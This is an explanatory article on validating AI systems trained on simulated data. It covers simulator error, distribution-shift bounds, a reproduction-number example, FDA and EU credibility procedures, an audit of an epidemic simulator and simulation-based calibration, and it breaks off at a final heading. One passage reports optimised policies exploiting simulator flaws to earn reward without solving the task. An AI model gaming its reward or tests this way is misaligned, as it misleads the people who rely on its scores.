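# Validating AI systems trained on simulated data

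## Why a good score in the simulator is not enough

Some AI systems learn most or all of what they can do from the output of a simulator, which is a program that produces artificial data from assumed rules. A learning algorithm adjusts a neural network until the network does well on this data, and the developers then use the network on real inputs. Simulators include physics engines, epidemic models, generators of synthetic records, and neural networks that have learned to imitate an environment. Validating a simulation-trained model means finding out whether it is accurate enough for a particular use in the world. The easiest test is to score the model on fresh data from the same simulator. A bad score is reason to stop, but even a good score leaves a large part of the possible error unmeasured.

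Developers accept this problem because real data are often hard or impossible to get. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, list acquisition cost, privacy, safety and the scarcity of labelled examples among the reasons. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk by trial and error, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) equates with months of continuous operation on hardware. A new disease has no past epidemics for a forecaster to learn from, so the forecasting network Mantis was trained on simulated outbreaks. An inference network, which estimates a hidden quantity from observations, may have no real examples to learn from because nobody ever observes the right answer. In a simulator, the right answer is known because the program chose it before generating the data.

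These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour from its own physical experience, with no simulator. But they had designed the 1.2 kg robot to withstand the wear of learning and to be easy to repair. Nearly all current research on walking robots still starts in simulation.

### What the model learns

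Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Learning From Simulators*, give a theory of prediction networks that train only on simulated data. Their simulator first draws a setting θ (parameter values, and sometimes a choice between model structures) from a distribution that its designers chose. It runs the mechanism, say the spread of an infection, under that setting. It then passes the outcome through an observation model, which adds noise, delays and gaps, and stores the resulting observation x beside the right answer y. Training on a large number of such pairs searches for the function with the smallest average loss. When the loss is squared error, the best possible function is

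f*(x) = E[y | x],

the average answer over all the simulated cases that produce the observation x, each counted as often as the simulator produces it. Dudley and Eisenberg prove that the network's expected loss approaches that of f* as the simulated data grow, provided that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the best fit.

So the network gives the best available answer under the simulator's distribution. In Bayesian terms, the designers' choice of settings acts as the prior, and the network's output approximates the mean of the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown quantity given the data. If the simulator never generates a setting, the network gives it no weight, whatever the observation.

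In one experiment, Dudley and Eisenberg simulated 60,000 epidemics. Half came from the SIR model, in which people are susceptible, infectious or recovered, and half from the SEIR model, which adds a stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart. It was wrong on about 4% of 12,000 held-out epidemics, compared with 9.2% for the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical method for choosing between models. The held-out epidemics came from the same two models as the training set, with the same parameter ranges and noise. The 4% error rate therefore applies to epidemics simulated this way and doesn't estimate the error on a real outbreak, which may not follow either model.

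### Learning error and simulator error

The error of such a model on real cases has two avoidable parts. Learning error is how far the network falls short of f*, because the network is too small, there is too little simulated data or training stopped too early. Simulator error is the error added by differences between the simulator and the world. A network that has learned the simulated task badly will score badly on held-out simulated data, so this test reveals learning error. It cannot reveal simulator error, because the test data share any false assumptions behind the training data, and a model that shares them too will score well.

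Learning error and simulator error also have different remedies. More simulated data and a larger network reduce learning error but not simulator error. A richer simulator can reduce simulator error, but each added mechanism gives the network more to disentangle, so learning error can rise. Dudley and Eisenberg describe a case in which a simulator contains the true process, along with many irrelevant ones, and still yields a poor model because the task has become too hard for the available training.

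### How large the real error can be

A standard inequality connects performance in the two worlds. Let the loss on each case lie between 0 and 1. For a classifier, that can simply mean 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then for any model

real error ≤ simulated error + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the simulated and the real distribution of cases, a case being an observation together with its right answer. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. For a classifier the proof takes one line: "the model is wrong" is itself an event, so its probability in the world can exceed its probability in the simulator by at most TV.

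A model with 2% simulated error and a distance of 0.3 can therefore have a real error of up to 32%. Nothing implies that it will. The worst case arises only if the situations that the world produces more often than the simulator are also the ones that the model gets wrong. (Dudley and Eisenberg's main theorem compares the model with the best possible predictor for the real world. There the distance counts twice, because that ideal predictor may do better in the world than in the simulator.)

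*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a version of this inequality as the first result to relate a model's performance on two different distributions. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) traces the simple form to 2010 work by Ben-David and colleagues and calls it over-pessimistic. The simple form allows a model's mistakes to fall on any set of cases, but a real classifier may be able to make only certain patterns of mistakes.

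In practice, the bound seldom gives a usable number. Computing the distance requires the real distribution of observations paired with correct answers, and anyone who had that could measure the real error directly. Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge this and suggest comparing parts of the simulator, such as its reporting delays or sensor noise, with real records. But a guarantee needs an upper limit on the distance, and these comparisons give only a lower one. To get an upper limit, they combine the comparisons with expert knowledge of which parameters and mechanisms are plausible. This approach seems weakest for mechanisms that no expert has thought of, which are the ones that matter most.

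Even when the distance between the simulated and real distributions is known, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a simulated sensor with normally distributed noise reads a tenth of a standard deviation too high. The distance is 0.04 for a single reading but 0.99 for an input of 2,500 independent readings with the same offset. The bound then allows an error of nearly 100%, even if the offset does not affect the model's output. Images and long recordings also combine many readings, so small, harmless differences can add up until the two distributions barely overlap. Dudley and Eisenberg's test of the theory is consistent with this. They built both the simulated and the "real" world, shifted the "real" one away from the simulator by a known amount, and found that the error rose smoothly with the shift and stayed below a worst-case bound that they describe as conservative.

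### Where the gap comes from

A simulator can differ from the real world without making a system trained in it perform worse there. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well the same policy does in each. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a robot or other agent uses to choose its actions. The sim-to-real gap that a validator has to measure is the performance gap. The paper points out that a simulator can't replicate the world exactly and doesn't need to, as long as the policy is robust to the differences. The differences that do reduce performance have several sources.

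The true value of a parameter may lie outside the range that the simulator sampled, because friction, mass and aerodynamic properties are hard to measure and can change over time. It matters less if the simulator samples some values within the range too often or too rarely. Dudley and Eisenberg argue that a network can cope with cases that are too rare in the simulated data, as long as they appear at all.

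A missing mechanism is harder to repair because no setting of the simulator can reproduce the real process. This is called misspecification. Most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, but real limbs bend and vibrate under load, and more data from the same rigid model will not correct that error.

A simulator may also model a process correctly but misrepresent how it is measured. Many simulators add plain Gaussian noise to sensor readings, whereas a real depth camera's errors vary with range and surface. In epidemics, the measurements are reported case counts. If health authorities miss a constant share of cases, the early growth rate stays the same, as *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* shows. If that share changes, it can distort the growth rate and the estimates based on it. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling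 early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, cite an early COVID-19 analysis whose estimate of the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects, fell from 5.47 to 3.30 when reporting was assumed to have changed twofold over three days.

Simulators also leave out features of the real setting, such as uneven ground, lens flare, a battery whose voltage drops under load, lost data packets, or a safety mechanism that exists only in the laboratory. These may look minor to an engineer, but any of them can put the policy in a situation that training never covered.

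Training can also produce misleading scores, because an optimiser favours whatever scores highest, and exploiting a flaw in the simulator can score as well as a real solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects early examples. In one, the simulator used a rule of thumb to decide how coarsely to compute the physics, and the creatures that evolved in it shrank to a few cells, which triggered large time steps and the errors that come with them. Lupu and colleagues found a behaviour that earned a high reward in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, argues that a low-fidelity simulator is valid only over a bounded region, and that training pushes a policy out of that region because it can gain reward there from behaviour the simulator cannot penalise. This explanation is plausible,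 but the study did not test it, because the researchers never ran an unconstrained policy on the robot.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies inside neural networks that imitate the motion of a four-legged robot. Some of these policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulator but in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model. Singh used no hardware, so the result is a disagreement between two simulators, but it shows that a policy can score well in the simulator it was trained in and still fail in another. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of one learned simulator. All 18 predicted the physics model's motion better than the original over short horizons, yet 13 still produced failing policies. One likely reason is that a policy determines which states it visits, so a simulator can be accurate on recorded motion but wrong in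 the states the policy reaches.

### A worked example: the reproduction number

Exploited flaws tend to produce visible failures, such as a robot falling over, but an inference network can be wrong without any visible sign, for example when it estimates the basic reproduction number R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. In the SIR model, infectious people transmit at a rate β and recover at a rate γ, so the infectious period lasts D = 1/γ days on average. R0 equals β/γ, and early in an outbreak cases grow exponentially at the rate r = β − γ. From this, Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives the relation R0 = 1 + rD, provided that the estimate of the infectious period comes from an independent source.

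Suppose developers train a network on simulated outbreaks in which the transmission rate β varies but the infectious period D is always 5 days. The network learns R0 = 1 + 5r, where r is the daily growth rate, and this is exactly right for every outbreak in the simulator. Given the case curve of a real outbreak that grows at 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week, the network outputs an R0 of 1.5. If the real infectious period is 10 days, the correct value is 2.0.

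| | Infectious period D | β per day | γ per day | Growth r per day | R0 | Herd-immunity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 5 days | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Real outbreak | 10 days | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 50% |

The last column gives the threshold, 1 − 1/R0, which is the share of people who must be immune before the infection can no longer spread. This formula holds in the simplest models, but *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* notes that it gives only a lower limit in models with households. A vaccination campaign that reached 40% of the population would look sufficient based on the network's answer, but it would fall well short of the share needed to stop the outbreak.

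The growth curve alone cannot reveal the mistake, because both rows of the table produce the same early curve and the real input looks exactly like the simulated ones. Tests on held-out simulated outbreaks show no error. Simulation-based calibration, which tests a model's stated uncertainty on data from its own simulator, would not detect the problem either. The bound does not help because, leaving noise aside, a given growth rate never comes with the same R0 in the simulation and in reality, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The network errs without warning because the simulator did not represent something that matters.

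According to Dudley and Eisenberg, a network can learn a hidden quantity only if any two settings that produce the same observations also share the same value of that quantity. This condition holds inside the simulator, where the infectious period D is fixed at 5 days, so a developer who checked it there would find nothing wrong. It fails in the real world, where D can differ. Varying D during training would make the network's answer better reflect the uncertainty about D, but the answer could still be wrong. If, at a given growth rate, every infectious period from 5 to 10 days were equally likely in the simulator, the network would output 1.75, and a version that reported its uncertainty would give a range from 1.5 to 2.0. Only information from outside the growth curve can narrow that range.

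R0 is hardest to estimate early in an outbreak, when governments most want it. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* finds that both rates of the SIR model can in principle be recovered from the full curve of new infections. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) studies how soon this happens with noisy observations of simulated outbreaks. Early data quickly determined the growth rate but left R0 uncertain, and increasing the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40 helped little.

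Estimates of R0 from the first weeks of COVID-19 show the same dependence on assumptions. Park and colleagues compared seven that appeared between 23 and 26 January 2020. Most relied on similar case reports from China, yet their central values ranged from about 2 to 5.5. Park and colleagues attributed the spread mainly to differences in methods and assumptions. Even a correct average duration is not enough to determine R0, because the result also depends on how durations vary around that average. In their more general formula, a growth rate of 0.1 per day and a mean of 10 days between one infection and the next give an R0 of 2.0 if those intervals follow an exponential distribution, and 2.7 if they are all the same length.

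Several models of the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic had no separate term for a whole mechanism, infection from the bodies of the dead. Weitz and Dushoff (2015), in *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, showed that very different mixtures of transmission before and after death produce virtually the same early epidemic. For an outbreak with a characteristic growth time of 21 days, the model without post-death transmission gave an R0 of 1.95, and the estimate rose with the share of infections caught from the dead. Case counts could not determine that share, so the evidence came from contact tracing. Of 701 patients, 67 reported contact with someone who had died of Ebola and with no living case, and another 148 reported contact with both.

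## Stating the intended use and examining the simulator

Whether an error matters depends on what the model is for. The wrong R0 in the worked example would put a vaccination target far off, but it would have little effect on a projection of next week's cases, which early in an outbreak needs only the growth rate. A validator therefore starts by stating the intended use, including which decision the model will inform, under what conditions, and how much error is tolerable. Without this, the validator has no standard for judging whether the simulator is good enough.

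### Writing a claim that can fail

Suppose a state health department is considering a forecasting network trained on simulated epidemics. "The network forecasts outbreaks accurately" is useless as a claim because no result could contradict it. It leaves open which outbreaks, how far ahead and how accurately. A usable version might read:

> The network estimates the probability that a US state's influenza admissions will exceed 500 in the week after next. It is intended for states with more than a million people and at least eight weeks of reported admissions, in winters without a new strain. When it gives a probability near 10%, admissions exceed 500 between 5% and 15% of the time. The department will open an extra ward whenever the probability is above 10%.

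This version specifies the quantity, the population, the conditions and the tolerated error. The 10% threshold comes from weighing the losses from the two possible wrong decisions. Let C be the loss from opening a ward that turns out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from lacking one that was needed. If p is the probability that the department will need the ward, the expected loss is (1 − p)C if it opens the ward and pL if it doesn't. Opening is the better choice when p is greater than C/(C + L), which is 10% if L is nine times C. The network therefore has to be well calibrated around 10%. Predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% hardly matters, since the department would open the ward either way.

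A validator can also work out in advance what would refute the claim. If admissions exceeded 500 in 25 out of 100 such weeks, spread over different states and winters, the department should not rely on the network. The claim does not cover pandemic strains, so success in ordinary winters would not justify using the network during a pandemic.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty analysis

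Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. It needs no real-world data, and it doesn't test whether the model's assumptions are true, such as whether people stay infectious for five days. In the SIR model with the simulator's rates from the worked example, early infections should grow by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, per day. A program that advances the epidemic in whole-day steps multiplies them by 1.1 instead, and after 30 days its count is 13% too low. Half-day steps reduce the shortfall to 7%. Because the error roughly halves when the step size does, the step size is probably the cause, and the programmer can keep reducing it until the result stops changing noticeably.

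Validation means comparing the simulator with observations to find out whether its equations fit the world well enough for the intended use. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify a program with high confidence, but that validation is the major bottleneck.

Uncertainty analysis examines how uncertainty in a simulator's inputs, parameters and structure affects its output. In the relation R0 = 1 + rD, a growth rate r between 0.08 and 0.12 per day and an infectious period D between 5 and 10 days give an R0 between 1.4 and 2.2. But the relation is an assumption, and the more general formula of Park and colleagues can give values outside that range. Varying only the parameters will miss this structural uncertainty.

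Practice is often looser than these definitions suggest. In *Verification and Validation in the Real World*, Thiesing (2025) drew on practitioner interviews and industry case studies and found that modellers relied on sanity checks, expert opinion and stakeholder approval. The modellers often had incomplete data or were modelling a system that did not exist yet. Stakeholder approval is weak evidence about mechanisms that neither the stakeholders nor the modellers have thought of.

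### Truth and adequacy

Some philosophers of science object to the words "verification" and "validation". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true, because such a system is open, meaning that what happens in it depends on more than the model contains. Modellers know the inputs incompletely, leave out processes smaller than the model's grid, and rely on measurements that themselves depend on assumptions.

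If a prediction fails, something in the model is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which part. Concluding that the model is true because a prediction succeeds would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a different model might have succeeded too, or two errors might have cancelled out. Similarly, a person who promises to stay home if it rains may also be at home on a sunny day. The two outbreaks in the worked example are a simple case of this problem.

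Oreskes and colleagues also criticise the common practice in hydrology of tuning a model on the first part of a data set and "verifying" it on the second. When the model fits the second part badly, as it usually does, modellers tune it again, so the second part becomes more tuning data. Machine-learning developers do the same when they keep adjusting a network after looking at its test score. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can still support a model, but only by degrees.

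Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts much of this but argues that it is usually a mistake to try to confirm a model at all. Modellers already know that some of its assumptions are false, and if they take a good fit as support for the model in general, they may trust its other outputs without good reason. Parker proposes instead to test whether the model is adequate for a purpose. In the sense most useful to a validator, a model is adequate if people who use it in a specified way and specified circumstances are very likely to achieve their goal.

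One of Parker's examples is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea at particular places will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. The circumstances of use include working computers and a climate like today's. Whether the model is adequate depends on how they use it as well as on how closely it resembles the coast, because a simplification that amplifies errors in the starting conditions may be harmless if forecasters have a better way of estimating those conditions. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists applied the same idea by giving some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

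This reply makes validation possible by narrowing the claim, but it does not fully answer the original objection. A record of many storm-surge forecasts can show how reliable the model has been in one type of use. Relying on the model next year still assumes that next year's storms will be of the same type. No such record can exist when a decision is due on the long-term safety of a nuclear waste site, which is the case Oreskes and colleagues had in mind.

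### A risk-based procedure

Engineers have turned the idea of adequacy for a purpose into a procedure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computational models of medical devices, in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended it in its nine-step final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), a senior scientist at the agency, explained the guidance in an FDA webinar of the same title, partly through the example of a metal implant that might crack.

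1. The manufacturer states the question of interest, which must concern the world and not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to meet is specific enough.
2. The manufacturer states the context of use: what the model represents, and what other evidence will help answer the question. For the implant, simulations and physical fatigue tests together provide the safety factor.
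3. The manufacturer rates the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision would do. If the simulation is the only evidence and a fracture could kill, the risk is high.
4. The manufacturer chooses the evidence to collect. The guidance lists eight kinds, among them code verification, calibration results, and comparisons with bench tests, animals, patients or whole populations.
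5. For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer defines levels of rigour and picks one to match the risk. A bench test might use one sample, several samples, or enough for statistical analysis.
6. Before doing the work, the manufacturer argues that the planned evidence will be sufficient. The FDA recommends bringing the plan to the agency at this point.
7. The manufacturer carries out the plan.
8. The manufacturer judges whether the results support the intended use, for example by looking at how close the predictions come to a safety threshold.
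9. The manufacturer reports on the model's credibility separately from the results of the simulation study.

Step 6 seems the most valuable, because it makes the manufacturer commit to a standard before seeing the results. The rating in step 3 depends on the consequences of a wrong decision, not on how likely the model is to be wrong, so a well-tested model with a large influence on a dangerous decision still counts as high-risk and needs strong evidence. The procedure does not produce a score, and Brent Craven, an FDA science advisor, said in the agency's webinar that the final judgement often comes down to a justification, which can be somewhat subjective.

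### Rules for automated driving

The EU requires a similar procedure for automated vehicles. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of their driving systems, and its consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a part on virtual test tools. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it to add rules on automated valet parking but left the part on virtual test tools unchanged.

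A manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests as evidence must document the simulator in a "simulation handbook". It must state what the simulator will test, and justify both its assumptions and how far simulated results may differ from real ones. It must search for combinations of inputs that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour, estimate numerical errors, and identify the parameters with the greatest effect. It must then compare the simulator with real measurements, either part by part (sensors, steering, road environment) or as a whole. It must also work out how uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, and add safety margins where needed. The approval authority assesses these documents and may run its own physical tests. This process establishes the range of conditions in which the simulator can support the assessment.

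The EU regulation sets no general accuracy threshold. The manufacturer defines one in its own analysis, so much depends on how critically the authority reads that analysis. The regulation also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same manner in scenarios outside them, which seems to be more than evidence can show. The argument of Oreskes and colleagues implies that no finite set of successful comparisons can guarantee this.

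UN Regulation No 171, on systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, has its own credibility principles for virtual test tools. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that they require credible testing by methods such as simulation, track tests and real-world tests. These rules are not yet in force. A UN notice of July 2026 gives the parties to the underlying treaty six months, until about the end of January 2027, to block the draft, known as Regulation No 185.

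### Simulators used for training

These procedures are for simulators whose output serves as evidence, and they fit less well when the simulator supplies the training data. The FDA's device guidance covers only models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics. Pathmanathan classed a machine-learning model trained on such a model's results as a hybrid, and advised manufacturers to assess the two parts separately as far as possible. The EU's requirements apply to simulators used to validate a driving system, and they do not prevent a manufacturer from training and testing the system in the same simulator.

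Assessing the simulator and the AI system separately can miss errors that arise from combining them. An engineer who simulates an implant needs accurate results under a known set of loads, but a policy in training can end up in situations where the simulator is wrong, as Singh's experiments suggest. The frequency of cases also matters in training. Running an implant simulation a thousand times under one load and ten times under another does not change either result, but those frequencies become the prior of a network trained on the runs.

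The rating of model influence can also mislead. Suppose a company trains a robot entirely in simulation but submits only the results of real trials. It could rate the simulator's influence as low because none of its evidence is simulated, even though the simulator shaped everything the robot does. The company could defend that rating because real trials measure the robot's error directly, and a crude simulator can still produce a robust policy. But the trials are usually few, and what the simulator omits is a good guide to the conditions they should include.

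Newer guidance places more emphasis on the training data. The draft FDA guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which concerns drugs, takes the question of interest, context of use and model risk from V&V 40. It adds that the data used to develop a model should be relevant, representative and reliable. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* describes a framework from Sandia, a US national laboratory, that first requires proof that the data are credible. When the data are simulated, meeting these requirements means examining the program that generated them, including the settings it samples and the runs it discards.

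### An audit of Reservoir

*Reservoir* (Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, 2026) describes the open epidemic simulator of that name, and its data set of 500,000 simulated outbreaks, in enough detail for such an audit. The simulator supplied the training data for the forecaster Mantis, but anyone can use it for other purposes. Its developers cannot foresee every use, so they cannot easily judge whether it is adequate. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool of evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Each user therefore has to compare the simulator with their own claim, such as the one about influenza admissions.

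Reservoir simulates infections that spread between people, through carriers such as mosquitoes, or through the environment. It can vary the model's structure as well as its parameters. For example, a disease may or may not have a latent stage, and immunity may be permanent, temporary or absent. Populations range from 5,000 to 40 million. An observation model then turns the true infections into reported data by adding under-reporting, weekday patterns, laboratory noise and delays, each of which it switches on independently. The table shows some of the default distributions, with ranges calculated from the published formulas.

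| Quantity | Centre of the distribution | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| R0, person-to-person spread | mean 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.2 |
| Infectious period | median 5 days | 2.2 to 11.4 days |
| Latent period | median 5 days | 1.9 to 13.4 days |
| Duration of immunity | median 1 year | 70 days to 5.2 years |

These defaults avoid the fault in the earlier worked example, where the infectious period was always 5 days. In about 8% of draws, the infectious period exceeds 10 days. High values of R0 are rarer. Textbooks commonly put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, and only about one person-to-person draw in 40,000 exceeds 12. A network trained to estimate R0 would therefore have almost no examples like measles in a population without immunity. A forecasting model might be less affected, because a lower R0 with a shorter infectious period can produce equally fast growth.

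The frequency of each type of scenario deserves the same attention. By default, 80% of runs are endemic, with births, deaths and occasional imported cases, and only 25% include any intervention, such as isolation or school closures. These proportions may suit seasonal influenza, but most of the training data would not resemble an outbreak of a new pathogen that governments are trying hard to control.

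Dudley and colleagues list several omissions from the simulator, including behavioural feedback, such as people avoiding contact when they hear that cases are rising. Transmission can change in waves, but Reservoir sets the timing of those waves without regard to how many people are ill. A network trained on these data could therefore forecast peaks that are too high in places where people become cautious.

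Reservoir also leaves out the effects of limited hospital capacity. Real hospitals that are nearly full may turn away milder cases, which flattens the admissions curve, while simulated admissions keep rising with infections. This gap is serious for the influenza claim because it affects the weeks in which the department would have to act. The contact patterns and population structures are also synthetic, so a simulated population doesn't correspond to any particular US state. These omissions don't prove that the network would fail, but they show that the department should test it on real records from winters with crowded hospitals, from winters with visible public alarm, and from states with unusual age structures.

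The last item in the audit is the outbreaks that Reservoir discards. By default, it keeps endemic runs only if they produce at least five infections and other runs only if they produce at least ten. It replaces the rest with new draws. Dudley and colleagues point out that the retained parameters therefore no longer follow the stated prior. Reservoir is most likely to discard runs with an R0 near one, few initial infections or a short infectious period.

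A simple branching calculation, which assumes exponentially distributed infectious periods and no interventions, shows how large the shift can be. An outbreak that starts with one case has a 26% chance of causing at least ten more if R0 is 1.2, and a 67% chance if R0 is 3. If a user drew these two values equally often, only 28% of the retained outbreaks would have an R0 of 1.2. With Reservoir's default of 1 to 50 initial infections, that share would be 49%, so the shift nearly disappears. Endemic runs should almost always survive, because even the lowest importation rate brings in about 50 infections over the 5,000 simulated days.

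The discard rule thus matters little for forecasting an established epidemic, but a lot for judging whether a first imported case will start one. If a network were trained for the second purpose on outbreaks that each began with a single case, few outbreaks in its training data would die out early, and it would overestimate the danger. The user can avoid this by lowering both thresholds to zero, or by recording the discarded draws and restoring their weight in training.

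Reservoir stores the parameters of every retained run, so an auditor can also compare their actual distribution with the stated prior. The released files are a better basis for this comparison than the published description, which contains at least one inconsistency. Dudley and colleagues report a total of one billion simulated days, but 500,000 outbreaks at the stated length of 5,000 days each would span 2.5 billion.

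## Checking the model inside its own simulator

Once a validator knows what a simulator contains, the easiest way to test a network trained on it is to run the network on fresh simulated cases. If the network gives a single answer, the validator only needs to compute its error. A network that reports a posterior needs a stricter test, because its stated uncertainty can be wrong even when its central estimates are good. The simulator supplies the true parameter value behind each data set, so the validator can check whether the true values fall where the network's posteriors imply they should. This check doesn't require the exact posterior, which usually nobody can calculate, even inside the simulator.

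### Ranking the true value

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) does this by ranking. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, set out a general version. For a single parameter θ it works like this:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ* to produce a data set y.
3. Give y to the network and draw L samples from the posterior it reports.
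4. Count the samples that lie below θ*. This count, between 0 and L, is the rank of the true value. If some samples equal θ*, pick a rank at random among the tied positions.
5. Repeat several hundred times or more, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network's posterior is exact, all L + 1 ranks are equally likely. Drawing θ* from the prior and then y from the simulator gives the same joint distribution as drawing y first and then θ* from the exact posterior given y. So for any particular y, θ* and the L posterior samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and θ* has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank. Since this holds for every y, it also holds when averaged over y.

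SBC can be slow with traditional methods, which must refit the model for every simulated data set. A trained network produces a new posterior almost instantly, so the whole test may take only seconds.

### Reading the histogram

Suppose that the prior for θ is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the data consist of one observation y from N(θ, 1). The exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2). If a network outputs the right mean but half the right standard deviation, its 90% interval extends 1.645 of its own standard deviations to each side, or 0.82 of the correct standard deviations. A normal variable falls within 0.82 standard deviations of its mean 59% of the time, so the network's 90% intervals contain the true value only that often.

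The table shows what the ranks would look like for this network and four others, calculated for a large number of samples L.

| What the network reports | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the middle fifth | Ranks in the highest tenth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 10% | 26% | 59% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
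| Mean too high by one standard deviation | 39% | 12% | 1% | 74% |
| The prior, whatever the data | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |

An overconfident network gives a U-shaped histogram, because the true value often lies outside nearly all the samples. An underconfident one gives a hump. A slope indicates bias. If the estimates are too high, most samples lie above the true value, so low ranks are too common. The direction of the bias is easy to get wrong. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) also count samples below the true value, but in one caption they interpret a shortage of low ranks as overestimation, when by their formula it means underestimation.

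Chance also affects the histogram. In 1,000 simulations, each tenth should contain about 100 ranks, give or take 19. The half-width network would put about 260 in each end tenth, a clear excess. A network that understated the standard deviation by only 5% would put about 112 in each, and its histogram could easily look flat. A flat histogram is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from more simulations. Modrák and colleagues generally prefer plots to a pass-or-fail test because a plot also gives an idea of what is wrong.

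### A network that ignores the data

The last row of the table is identical to the first. A network that learns nothing from the data and returns the prior for every data set still passes the test, and its intervals have the right coverage, because the true value and the samples are then all independent draws from the prior.

The errors are still there, but they cancel when the ranks for positive and negative y are pooled. When y is positive, the true value lies above the middle of the prior in 75% of cases, so high ranks are too common. When y is negative, low ranks are too common by the same amount. Modrák and colleagues show that whenever a wrong posterior for some quantity passes SBC, the ranks of that quantity are not uniform within some subset of the data.

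Many researchers thought this was an inherent limit of SBC. Modrák and colleagues show that it comes from ranking only the parameters, and that also ranking a quantity that depends on the data makes the test much stronger. They generally recommend the likelihood, the probability density of the observed data under a given parameter value. The validator computes the likelihood for the true value and for each sample, then ranks the true value's likelihood among those of the samples. In the example, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to y. If the network is correct, the true value should have a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen sample half the time. If the network returns the prior, this happens about 70% of the time, because samples drawn without regard to y tend to lie further from it.

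Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two correlated parameters and three data points. When the posterior equalled the prior, the likelihood revealed the fault after a handful of simulations. When the posterior left out one of the three data points, about 20 simulations were enough. When it left out one point of 20, the likelihood of the whole data set still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, though the likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the error fairly quickly. A loop that starts one position too late could cause this fault, and a validator who didn't suspect it would have little reason to test that one point. The likelihood also revealed when the posterior had the wrong correlation between the parameters but the right distribution for each, an error that ranking each parameter separately did not detect.

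In theory, a validator can detect any wrong posterior by ranking a suitable quantity that depends on the data. Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact posterior density to the reported one is such a quantity, but a validator who could compute it wouldn't need the test. Many developers train inference networks because they can't compute even their simulator's likelihood. A simpler quantity may be enough. In the example, the validator could rank θ when y is positive and −θ when y is negative. The two errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the true value lies in the upper half of the ranks 75% of the time.

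Checking how narrow the posteriors are also helps. Bürkner and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest of the well-calibrated methods, meaning the one with the smallest uncertainty regions. One score that combines calibration and sharpness is the average logarithm of the ratio of the reported density to the prior density, both taken at the true value. In the example, the exact posterior scores 0.35 and the prior scores 0. The half-width network scores −0.46, which is worse than a network that learned nothing and simply returned the prior.

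### Random reference points

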